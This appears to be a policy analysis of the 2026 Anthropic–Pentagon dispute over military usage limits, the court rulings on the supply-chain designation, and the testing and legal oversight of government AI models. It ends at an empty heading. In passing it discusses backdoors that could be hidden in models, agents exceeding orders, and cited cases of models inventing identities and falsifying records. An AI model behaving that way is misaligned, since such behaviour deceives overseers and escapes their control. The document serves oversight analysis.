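Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. A supplier's terms approach a veto only when the buyer has no alternative, and in early 2026 the Pentagon had almost none on its classified networks. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes Michael's promise in May that "never again will we be single-threaded with any one model". With several suppliers, the Pentagon loses much less by tolerating one company's exclusions. The Pentagon's veto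 complaint was therefore most reasonable when the dispute began and has become less so since.

People who distrust the Pentagon also have reasons to object to company control. A company can change its terms whenever it likes or when its owners tell it to, and a limit that depends on one chief executive's conscience could end when that executive leaves. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during a few months of negotiation. In November 2026 it went public, and its shareholders may care more about contracts.

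OpenAI takes a middle position. In July 2026 it wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Legislation would answer most of the objections on both sides. If Congress banned the two uses, they would no longer be lawful purposes, every supplier would be under the same rule, and no officer would have to call a company. Amodei's complaint that the law has fallen behind is an argument for Congress to act, with the contract as a stopgap.

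Michael describes Anthropic's terms as much broader than the two exclusions. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained on CNBC on November 20 that they rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He may have been thinking of defense contractors who use the ordinary commercial Claude, which has stricter terms than the Pentagon's version. If so, his complaint is reasonable as it applies to contractors, because a company that designs missiles needs software it can use for that work. But the two sides were not deadlocked over this issue in February.

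In Anthropic's appeal, 15 groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting the company, including former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One outsider, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government. The number of briefs is a poor measure of who is right, and several may have been more about how the Pentagon punished Anthropic than about whether companies should set limits. But the briefs do show that people who have run armed forces don't all share the Pentagon's view.

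### From negotiation to blacklist

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its usage restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from December 4 until March 4, and the district court describes their exchanges as respectful throughout.

The dispute worsened in January, when an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software contractors about its use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press articles in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that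 use. Michael later wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both too dangerous to buy and so necessary that the government must dictate the terms.

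Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on March 3, under two separate laws. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", though he had described Anthropic as a hostile party in a memo two days earlier.

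Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because one of the laws sends every challenge to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The first rulings differed. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California issued an injunction that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation challenged in her court, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

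From then on, military contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. Other agencies could keep buying it, and some wanted to. In April, according to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, while Amodei and White House officials discussed where else the government might use it.

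### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

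Much of her reasoning depends on timing. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months, gave it a top-secret clearance and praised its product. The record doesn't mention a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. But they also told the court that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a model, whatever the contract allowed. If that was the Pentagon's fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by accepting the contract term on February 27.

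The fear that a developer could hide behavior in a model has some basis. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect one as it would a piece of hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Research on hidden triggers supports them, since a developer could train a model to behave differently in rare circumstances that a buyer's tests would miss. But models from OpenAI, Google and xAI carry the same risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind. By the government's own account, Anthropic differed only in that officials no longer trusted it.

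In early September Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (*Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Milwaukee Sun). He was right about the law, because Lin had no power over the second designation. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
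| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

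Most of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good, but held that the definition depends on what a company does, whatever its reasons. It didn't matter that Anthropic couldn't access Claude after delivery, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't rely on software that stays "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the court. Where the law was ambiguous, the judges leaned towards the government because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

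The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, though they had essentially the same evidence on that question. Both could be partly right, because they were judging different measures. A dispute over a contract term is a believable reason for removing one supplier from the Pentagon's own systems. But it doesn't explain why Hegseth told a company that sells boots to the Army to stop using Claude in its payroll department, so punishment is the better explanation for that order.

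The Pentagon could apply the majority's reasoning to any of its AI suppliers, because every developer trains its models and every trained model declines some requests. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, like the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage". Her reading seems more natural, because a supplier that states its restrictions in the contract is hardly manipulating anyone. The majority could fairly answer that a model that stops working in a battle does the same damage whatever the supplier's motives.

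Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

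By late November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the dissent makes a rehearing more likely. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's permanent injunction in the California case was still in force in October, with no further developments.

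Other developers have probably noticed what the dispute cost Anthropic. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted it. Yet it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A very large company with many civilian customers can apparently survive a dispute with the Pentagon, at least when a judge blocks the harshest measures, but a startup that sells mainly to the military probably couldn't.

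### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's agreement of February 2026, amended in March, seems to give both OpenAI and the Pentagon what they wanted. It uses the "all lawful purposes" wording. But according to OpenAI's July statement of principles, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions". The first two are very close to the exclusions that Anthropic lost its contract over.

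The exclusions may only restate what current law and Pentagon policy already prohibit, in which case they don't limit the military and would disappear if the law or policy changed. Or they may go further than the law, in which case the phrase "all lawful purposes" is inaccurate. The first reading fits the Pentagon's behavior better. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns and would never have a veto, and three days later he blacklisted the company for insisting on two limits. It would be odd for the department to grant a competitor the same limits within hours unless it believed they wouldn't restrict it.

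The exclusions are also loosely worded. If a model ranks possible targets and a drone then attacks the first one on the list, the model arguably doesn't "direct" the weapon, because another program gives the order. Surveillance of 50,000 people in one city might not count as "mass", and surveillance aimed at foreigners that also collects data on many Americans might not count as "domestic". Lawyers for the Pentagon would presumably argue for the narrow reading each time. Anthropic's terms used similar words and had the same problem, but Anthropic at least had a record of refusing to give them up.

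The rest of OpenAI's protection is technical. If its cloud-only service works as it describes, with its own classifiers and cleared staff, the company doesn't have to rely entirely on the Pentagon's promises. Amodei dismissed this arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the news site The Information published, and the district court quotes the phrase. He was writing about a rival on the day he lost his largest government customer, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. If OpenAI's classifiers can block requests, they are a stronger safeguard than Anthropic itself had on Claude Gov.

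OpenAI's arrangement also undermines the Pentagon's main argument against Anthropic. Anthropic could do nothing to Claude Gov after delivery, whereas OpenAI can change its classifiers at any time and could, in principle, block a request in the middle of an operation. On the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, that makes OpenAI the greater supply-chain risk. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, but if trust is the test, the law lets the secretary choose between companies based on how well they get along with the secretary.

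### Google and xAI

Much less is known about what Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January order and the wording of the May 2026 agreements suggest that both accepted lawful-use terms. A contract can combine such terms with exclusions that the Pentagon doesn't mention, as OpenAI's does. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had raised no concerns suggests that neither company fought for limits the way Anthropic did. But he was pressing Amodei to give in, so he had good reason to make him feel alone.

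| Company | "All lawful purposes" | Stated exclusions | Company's own control after delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Refused | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | None |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions | Classifiers and cleared staff, by OpenAI's account |
| Google | Very likely accepted | Unclear | Unclear |
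| xAI | Very likely accepted | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why terms and refusals limit different things

Usage terms apply to a program, but a model refuses individual requests based only on the text it receives, without information about what the user's organization is doing as a whole. Usage terms and refusals therefore often conflict over the same task.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
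| --- | --- | --- |
| **The contract allows the task** | Analyzing foreign intelligence | Explaining an insurgent group's ambushes, if the model is the public GPT-5.2 |
| **The contract forbids the task** | Summarizing one American's records, as part of a program that covers millions | Helping to make a biological weapon |

Anthropic's two exclusions are hard to enforce through model refusals. A request to summarize one person's travel and purchases looks harmless, even if it is one of a million, and a bank investigating fraud might make the same request. Similarly, a model that labels vehicles in a photograph cannot detect whether an officer will check the labels or a missile will follow them automatically. Training a model to refuse all such requests would make it useless for ordinary intelligence work. A contract can prohibit the whole program, so Anthropic needed the clause and could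 not rely on Claude's refusals alone.

Refusals can stop some uses that a contract can't, because they work instantly and apply even to users who have never read the contract. According to the D.C. Circuit, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company trains Claude to respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. If an officer openly asked Claude to compile a list of Americans who had criticized the president, the model might well decline, even under a contract that allows all lawful purposes.

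Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over contract terms, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion partly because of model refusals like those at the CDC. To avoid both kinds of limit, the Pentagon would need a contract with no excluded uses and a model that refuses very little. In a draft clause, it asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", which fits that aim.

Steptoe reports that the Pentagon told the court it feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. A commander can read a contract beforehand and plan around it, but she may discover a refusal only when she needs the answer. In this respect, refusals are a worse limit than contract terms, even for people who want the military to have limits. If Anthropic had to choose between them, an openly stated exclusion would be fairer to the officer who depends on the model.

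### Whether a developer would know about a breach

Anthropic could not see how Claude Gov was being used, so it could not have known from its own systems whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two exclusions. The district court calls the terms "a purely contractual limit". If an intelligence unit had used Claude Gov to profile a million Americans, only members of the unit, their colleagues, and the contractor hosting the model could have reported it, and most of them would have broken secrecy laws by telling a journalist.

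OpenAI should be able to see more, since its classifiers process every request and some of its employees have clearances. But the classifiers would face the same difficulty as the model, because each request in a surveillance program can look ordinary. To spot the program, someone would have to notice a pattern across many thousands of requests and know whether the people in them were Americans. It is not public whether OpenAI keeps the records to do this on a classified service, or whether the Pentagon lets OpenAI's cleared staff read them. An employee who found a breach might be unable to describe it to uncleared executives, who would then have to decide how to respond without knowing what had happened.

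The remedies are also weak. OpenAI could end its contract, but after September's ruling it would risk the designation that Anthropic received. It could sue, but the government could argue that the evidence is secret. It could tighten a classifier without announcing the reason, which would work immediately but would closely resemble the manipulation that the D.C. Circuit described.

A contractual exclusion still has some value. Most officers follow rules that their own lawyers tell them about, and a written ban gives those lawyers a rule to cite. An officer is also better placed to refuse an improper order if the contract forbids what she has been told to do. The exclusion depends on the conscience and caution of people inside the department, and the developer contributes little after signing.

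In the one known case where Anthropic asked how the military had used its model, it had to ask a contractor. The question was a modest form of enforcement, and Anthropic did not object once it had an answer. Michael still cited the episode in the memo justifying the blacklisting, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the episode as evidence of a national-security risk. Other suppliers now have a good reason not to ask how the military uses their models.

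## What testing and legal oversight these deployments receive

If suppliers stop asking how the military uses their models, someone else has to check how the models behave. The developer can test a model before delivery, and the Pentagon's testers, a civilian testing center, inspectors general and Congress could examine it afterwards. Anthropic says it tested Claude Gov like its other models, but there seems to be no other public evidence that anyone has tested a government variant for misalignment.

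### Anthropic's claim of equal testing

Anthropic hasn't explained what "the same rigorous safety testing" means for Claude Gov, which is designed to refuse less, or published which tests it ran. If a standard test penalizes every answer about a classified document, Claude Gov should score poorly, and Anthropic would have to lower the passing score or disregard the result.

When a reporter contacted Anthropic soon after the July 2025 contracts for DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a company official cited an international certificate for AI management and Claude's high positions in public rankings for resisting jailbreaks and avoiding made-up answers. The official gave no details of any testing with or for the Pentagon. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, and the rankings presumably cover public models, since outsiders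 can't query Claude Gov. OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't respond to the reporter.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence on what its models can do, how they behave and which protections are in place. The reports must cover every publicly deployed model and some models the company uses internally. Claude Gov seems to fall into neither group, because only agencies working in classified environments can use it. Anthropic can add other models voluntarily. It could also argue that a report on the public Claude includes most of what readers need to know about a closely related model, though this argument is weaker if Anthropic trained Claude Gov further.

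Other parts of the policy do apply to government contracts. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The planned protections against chemical and biological weapons include classifier exemptions for trusted users, so supplying an agency with a model that has no blocking classifiers may well comply. Anthropic can remove material from a Risk Report because of national security restrictions or a customer's contract, but must disclose that it did so. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. The policy requires a full outside review only if the company's oversight trust asks for one, or if a report both has significant redactions and covers a model that can largely automate AI research.

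The policy does cover misalignment. One of its risk thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply mostly inside AI companies for now, and thinks it may later apply to systems within government. A model that helps analysts on Maven pick out targets arguably already meets the conditions about reliance and access. It's harder to see how sabotage there would lead to a global catastrophe, so a model could cause a great many deaths in a war and still fall well below this threshold.

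Anthropic also wrote *Claude's Constitution*, its main statement of how Claude should behave, for its "mainline, general-access Claude models". The document says that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. Claude Gov is probably one of these.

The exemption complicates the claim of equal testing because testers need a description of the intended behavior to test alignment. If the public Claude helps someone break into a foreign network, a tester can compare its conduct with the constitution and report a failure. If Claude Gov does the same, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic intended it. Anthropic may well have a private document for such cases, and a departure from the constitution can be harmless, such as reading secret files without objecting. But without a public standard or a system card, readers can learn very little about alignment from the claim of "the same testing."

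Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to its usage policy that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for lawful work such as combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence campaigns. But careful selection of agencies doesn't help anyone detect a model that misbehaves while working for a trustworthy one.

OpenAI, Google and xAI have their own safety frameworks, but none appears to have published a safety evaluation of a model version it provides for classified use.

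### What the contracts provide

The risk forecasts in the July 2025 contracts cover "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", according to contract language that The Intercept published. A company could therefore complete the forecasts without testing the version that the Pentagon already uses.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the reporters that the labs' forecasts have so far contained little evidence and emphasized dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also thinks the break-ins during the labs' own cyber tests cast doubt on their fitness to help build guardrails. That is a fair criticism of their security, but the developers learned more from those incidents about how such models fail than anyone else knows, so the Pentagon would be unwise to leave them out. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where the company's word is the only evidence, and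 the released documents don't show that anyone else must check it.

OpenAI's contract update of February 27, 2026 has a section called "System Oversight", and the government blacked out all of it. The section could cover OpenAI's monitoring of the model, the Pentagon's supervision of OpenAI, or rules about who may switch the service off. The xAI and Google papers that the government has released contain no such section. This doesn't show that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept has OpenAI's papers for classified networks but is still waiting for the other companies' equivalents, which may contain oversight clauses.

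The same update lets OpenAI place engineers inside military organizations, including combatant commands, to help staff use the system. These engineers may see more of the model's everyday behavior than anyone else at the company. They could notice within days if an agent kept trying to open files outside its task. But their job under the contract is to make the system work, and their success depends on the unit using the model more, so they have a reason to treat odd behavior as a bug to work around. It isn't public whether they must report such behavior to OpenAI's safety staff, or whether secrecy rules would let them.

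Without such access, a developer may not know how the military uses its model. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know. Whether or not Claude was involved, a developer that lacks this information can't check whether its model made a mistake, and so can't correct the fault in the next version.

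### Testing inside the Pentagon

In 2025 DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office how it had vetted the four companies' models before signing. A defense official replied that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks during the prototype work, and that it followed "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to elaborate. The office may have tested the models before signing, but if it had finished testing them, it could easily have said so without revealing secrets.

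Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the answer a missed opportunity. He wanted the department to commit to working with the companies on test and evaluation, the military's term for checking that equipment does what it should. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their models' weights, which would let it do much more than query a finished product. Anthropic told the reporter that it doesn't share its weights.

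Testers without access to a model's weights can only give it tasks and watch what it does. They can't look for internal warning signs like the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Having a copy of the model on a classified network doesn't guarantee this access, because a contractor may hold the copy under terms that forbid anyone to examine it.

The contracts' legal form may also have weakened testing. Khlaaf noted that some experimental and research projects don't require formal test and evaluation, but she considered it essential here because the Pentagon had announced that the models would address critical national security challenges. The Intercept reports that the 2025 prototypes became the basis for the tools now on the department's classified networks, so an exemption that makes sense for an experiment could carry over into operations unless someone retests the model when its status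 changes.

A single round of testing would not be enough. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which Khlaaf attributes to a change xAI made to Grok's standing instructions. If a military tester had approved the model a week earlier, the approval would not have covered the new behavior. The same problem arises when a developer supplies a new version, relaxes a classifier or connects a model to more tools, so the tester would have to repeat at least the main checks after every such change.

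The office best placed to test these systems independently has shrunk. Khlaaf said in 2025 that the Defense Department had recently cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in half. The office examines whether weapons and other major systems work under realistic conditions, and it reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The cut wasn't aimed at AI, and a smaller staff can still do good work, but the cut came as the department was adding products that change every few months and fail in unfamiliar ways.

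### Directives, memoranda and the civilian testing center

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use. A language model that sorts drone footage and suggests targets to an analyst is not a weapon by itself, so a unit can probably adopt one without this review, even if the analyst approves nearly all of its suggestions.

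A House proposal for fiscal 2027 would close much of this gap. The summary of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes an updated policy for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The policy would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and auditable records. It would also require rapid revalidation, which suits frequently updated software. Under this wording, the Pentagon would have to test a model that ranks targets for an officer, even if the model could not fire a weapon.

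President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came with a framework that banned some uses of AI in national security and required agencies to test, assess and monitor others that could do serious harm. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of the policies that followed from it. Agencies may no longer apply the framework's testing rules to the models they buy.

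In his strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" and asked for new models to reach his department within 30 days of their public release. A developer's own tests can fit that schedule because they happen before the release. If government testers first see the model on release day, the testing, security approval and installation must all fit within those 30 days.

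The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could help by starting its tests earlier. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and its work with its British counterpart to evaluate Kimi K3's cyber abilities shows that it has the technical skill to test a government variant. As Shanahan pointed out, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for the government to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

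CAISI can't stop the Pentagon from deploying a model, and none of its public evaluations seem to cover a government variant. Much of this kind of testing also measures what a model can do for an attacker, whereas a test of misalignment has to measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything, as the UK institute's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra did. An agency could read a report on a model's hacking ability and still not know whether the model would stay inside its assigned network.

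### What Congress has already required

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the defense secretary to create a cross-functional team for AI model assessment and oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team must write a department-wide framework with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

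This is probably the most important oversight provision now in force, because it covers models the department develops as well as those it buys. However, the team is part of the department it oversees, and the Congressional Research Service's summary doesn't mention misalignment. "Testing procedures" could include long trials in which an agent has a chance to exceed its orders, or could consist only of questions about logistics.

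Another provision requires a security policy for all the department's AI, covering threats such as poisoned training data, unauthorized access and jailbreaks. Jailbreak tests are hard to interpret for a model with reduced refusals. They normally count how often a trick gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. A model that agrees to nearly everything without a trick would have few successful jailbreaks, and a careless reader could mistake that low number for a sign of safety.

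For the intelligence agencies, the act calls for standards for testing "publicly available" AI models in classified environments on nine qualities, including safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Lawyers could disagree about whether "publicly available" covers a custom product like Claude Gov, which the public has never been able to use. If it doesn't, the standards wouldn't cover the most heavily altered models, although an agency could still choose to follow the standards for those models.

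The act also requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber assessment teams that support operational tests and might test these models. A separate task force must develop AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for experiments and training. These would be suitable for comparing a public model with versions that have reduced refusals or classifiers, though the Congressional Research Service doesn't describe any plan to do so.

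One provision of the act bans the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. DeepSeek R1 answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model in EdgeRunner AI's test. Congress imposed the ban because of where the company is based, so it doesn't affect an American model that refuses as rarely.

### The unfinished act for fiscal 2027

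The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act on July 22, 2026. The bill would create a program for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the program among the bill's main technology measures. Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), written by lawyers who advise contractors, calls it the first of its kind and notes that the provision would protect people who make disclosures but leaves other details vague.

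Under the draft, an incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, losing much of its performance, or operating "outside approved guardrails", according to Wiley. Contractors' employees could also report incidents. An agent that left its assigned network to attack an outside company would clearly count as an incident. The guardrail category would cover less for a government variant, which has fewer approved limits to break. For example, if the Pentagon had approved a model with no blocking classifiers, the model wouldn't be outside its guardrails when it carried out a request that a classifier would have stopped. That could still count as an incident if it caused unintended harm, and if somebody noticed the harm and connected it with the model.

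The same House bill would speed up deployment by requiring the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to build a framework for bringing new models onto the department's platforms quickly, including their security approval and governance. The two measures can work together, since a department that installs models quickly especially needs to know about failures. They also shift the emphasis from checking a model before use to learning from failures afterwards. That is reasonable for minor errors, such as a faulty travel form, but a poor approach to errors as serious as an attack on the wrong building.

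The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the FY 2027 NDAA calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The proposals also include a procurement rule change that would stop companies from training commercial models on government data, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. The change would protect secrets, but it might also stop a developer from using records of a military model's failures to improve the public model on which the next government variant is based.

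In mid-November it was unclear which of these provisions would survive. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate failed to open debate in July and hadn't returned to the bill, while committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both versions expire. Senator Tim Kaine expected the act to "get resolved at the same time" as the defense spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, and the parties were far apart on spending. The watchdog group POGO (2026) noted that the Senate might negotiate from its committee's text alone. In that case, senators would have no floor debate in which to add testing requirements.

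### A bill that names deceptive behavior

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the most relevant proposal, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would define a class of "high-consequence" uses, including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations that affect outside systems, autonomous weapons, and some analysis of people inside the United States. Before the Pentagon could use AI operationally for any of these, an official ranked under secretary or higher would have to confirm in writing that the department had met a list of requirements.

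The requirements would include realistic testing, under attack where feasible, and a legal review. The department would have to document known failure modes, train operators to shut the system down, keep logs that investigators can use, and continue monitoring after deployment. It would also have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days beforehand, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

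This bill stands out for its definition of an incident, which includes deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action by a model, if the Pentagon didn't already know about them. These are close to what researchers mean by misalignment. Astra's invented identities and the Hugging Face agents' falsified records would both count if they had occurred in a model the Pentagon used. The bill also applies to contracts for training, fine-tuning and hosting, so it would cover a contractor even if another company had made the original model.

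The proposal still has gaps. The approving official would work for the department that wants the model, and the department would have to notify Congress only when it first deploys a category of application. After notifying Congress about a model for targeting support, the Pentagon could perhaps replace it with a far more capable one without sending another notice. Requiring the department to repeat the tests and the notice after a major change of model would fix this.

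Like the authorization bills, Gillibrand's bill expires with the current Congress. She would have to reintroduce it in January, when her party takes over both chambers.

### Inspectors general and congressional committees

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have inspectors general, who serve as internal watchdogs. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents, interview staff and see classified material. An inspector general could therefore obtain records that few others outside the chain of command could see, such as the redacted oversight section of OpenAI's contract and the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor produced.

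The law lets the defense secretary block some of the inspector general's investigations to protect national security, but Congress must be told. The president can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did with the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Even a fully independent inspector general mostly checks whether officials followed the rules. If no rule requires testing for misalignment, an office that has never done it could still pass an audit. Inspectors would also need outside help to judge whether a test was adequate.

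Congressional committees can withhold money, change the law and question officials under oath. Intelligence agencies must keep the two intelligence committees informed of their activities, including secret ones. But committees mostly learn what agencies choose to tell them, and officials describing a successful operation may not mention that a model failed to follow an instruction. Members and their staff also have to oversee many other programs, from shipbuilding to satellites.

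Oversight may become more active in 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, said after the November election that overseeing the department would be his party's top priority on the committee. Greenberg Traurig reports that he wants more public testimony from senior officials, a revived investigations subcommittee and an examination of contracts awarded to private companies. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) also predicts close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracting. An obvious first step would be for a committee to request the signed "Mission Models" contract and each supplier's test results on the version it delivered. Party politics could focus these inquiries more on blame for the Anthropic dispute than on how the models behave. The House subcommittee that drafted the incident program is also losing its Republican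 chair, Don Bacon, who is retiring.

### Laws that exempt military use

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force among US allies, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private company. If a European defense ministry fine-tuned Llama to answer questions about ambushes, and only soldiers used it, the act's rules on high-risk systems would not apply. They could apply if the ministry later lent the model to police for ordinary criminal cases.

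The public model on which a special version is based may still fall under the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules give regulators information about the version available to European customers, but they don't require the developer to show that a special version on an American classified network behaves the same way.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closer to covering government variants because it regulates the developer. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and release information about new or substantially modified frontier models, which might include a heavily altered government variant. But the law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks it covers, and it lets companies redact their publications to protect national security. Anthropic addresses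 its SB 53 duties in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a gap in one doesn't prove a gap in the other.

Trump and leading Republicans in Congress wanted the fiscal 2026 defense act to override state AI laws, but the final text left the proposal out, according to MeriTalk. California can therefore still ask a developer about the model it trains, but it has little power over how a federal agency uses that model.

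### Speed and secrecy against independent tests

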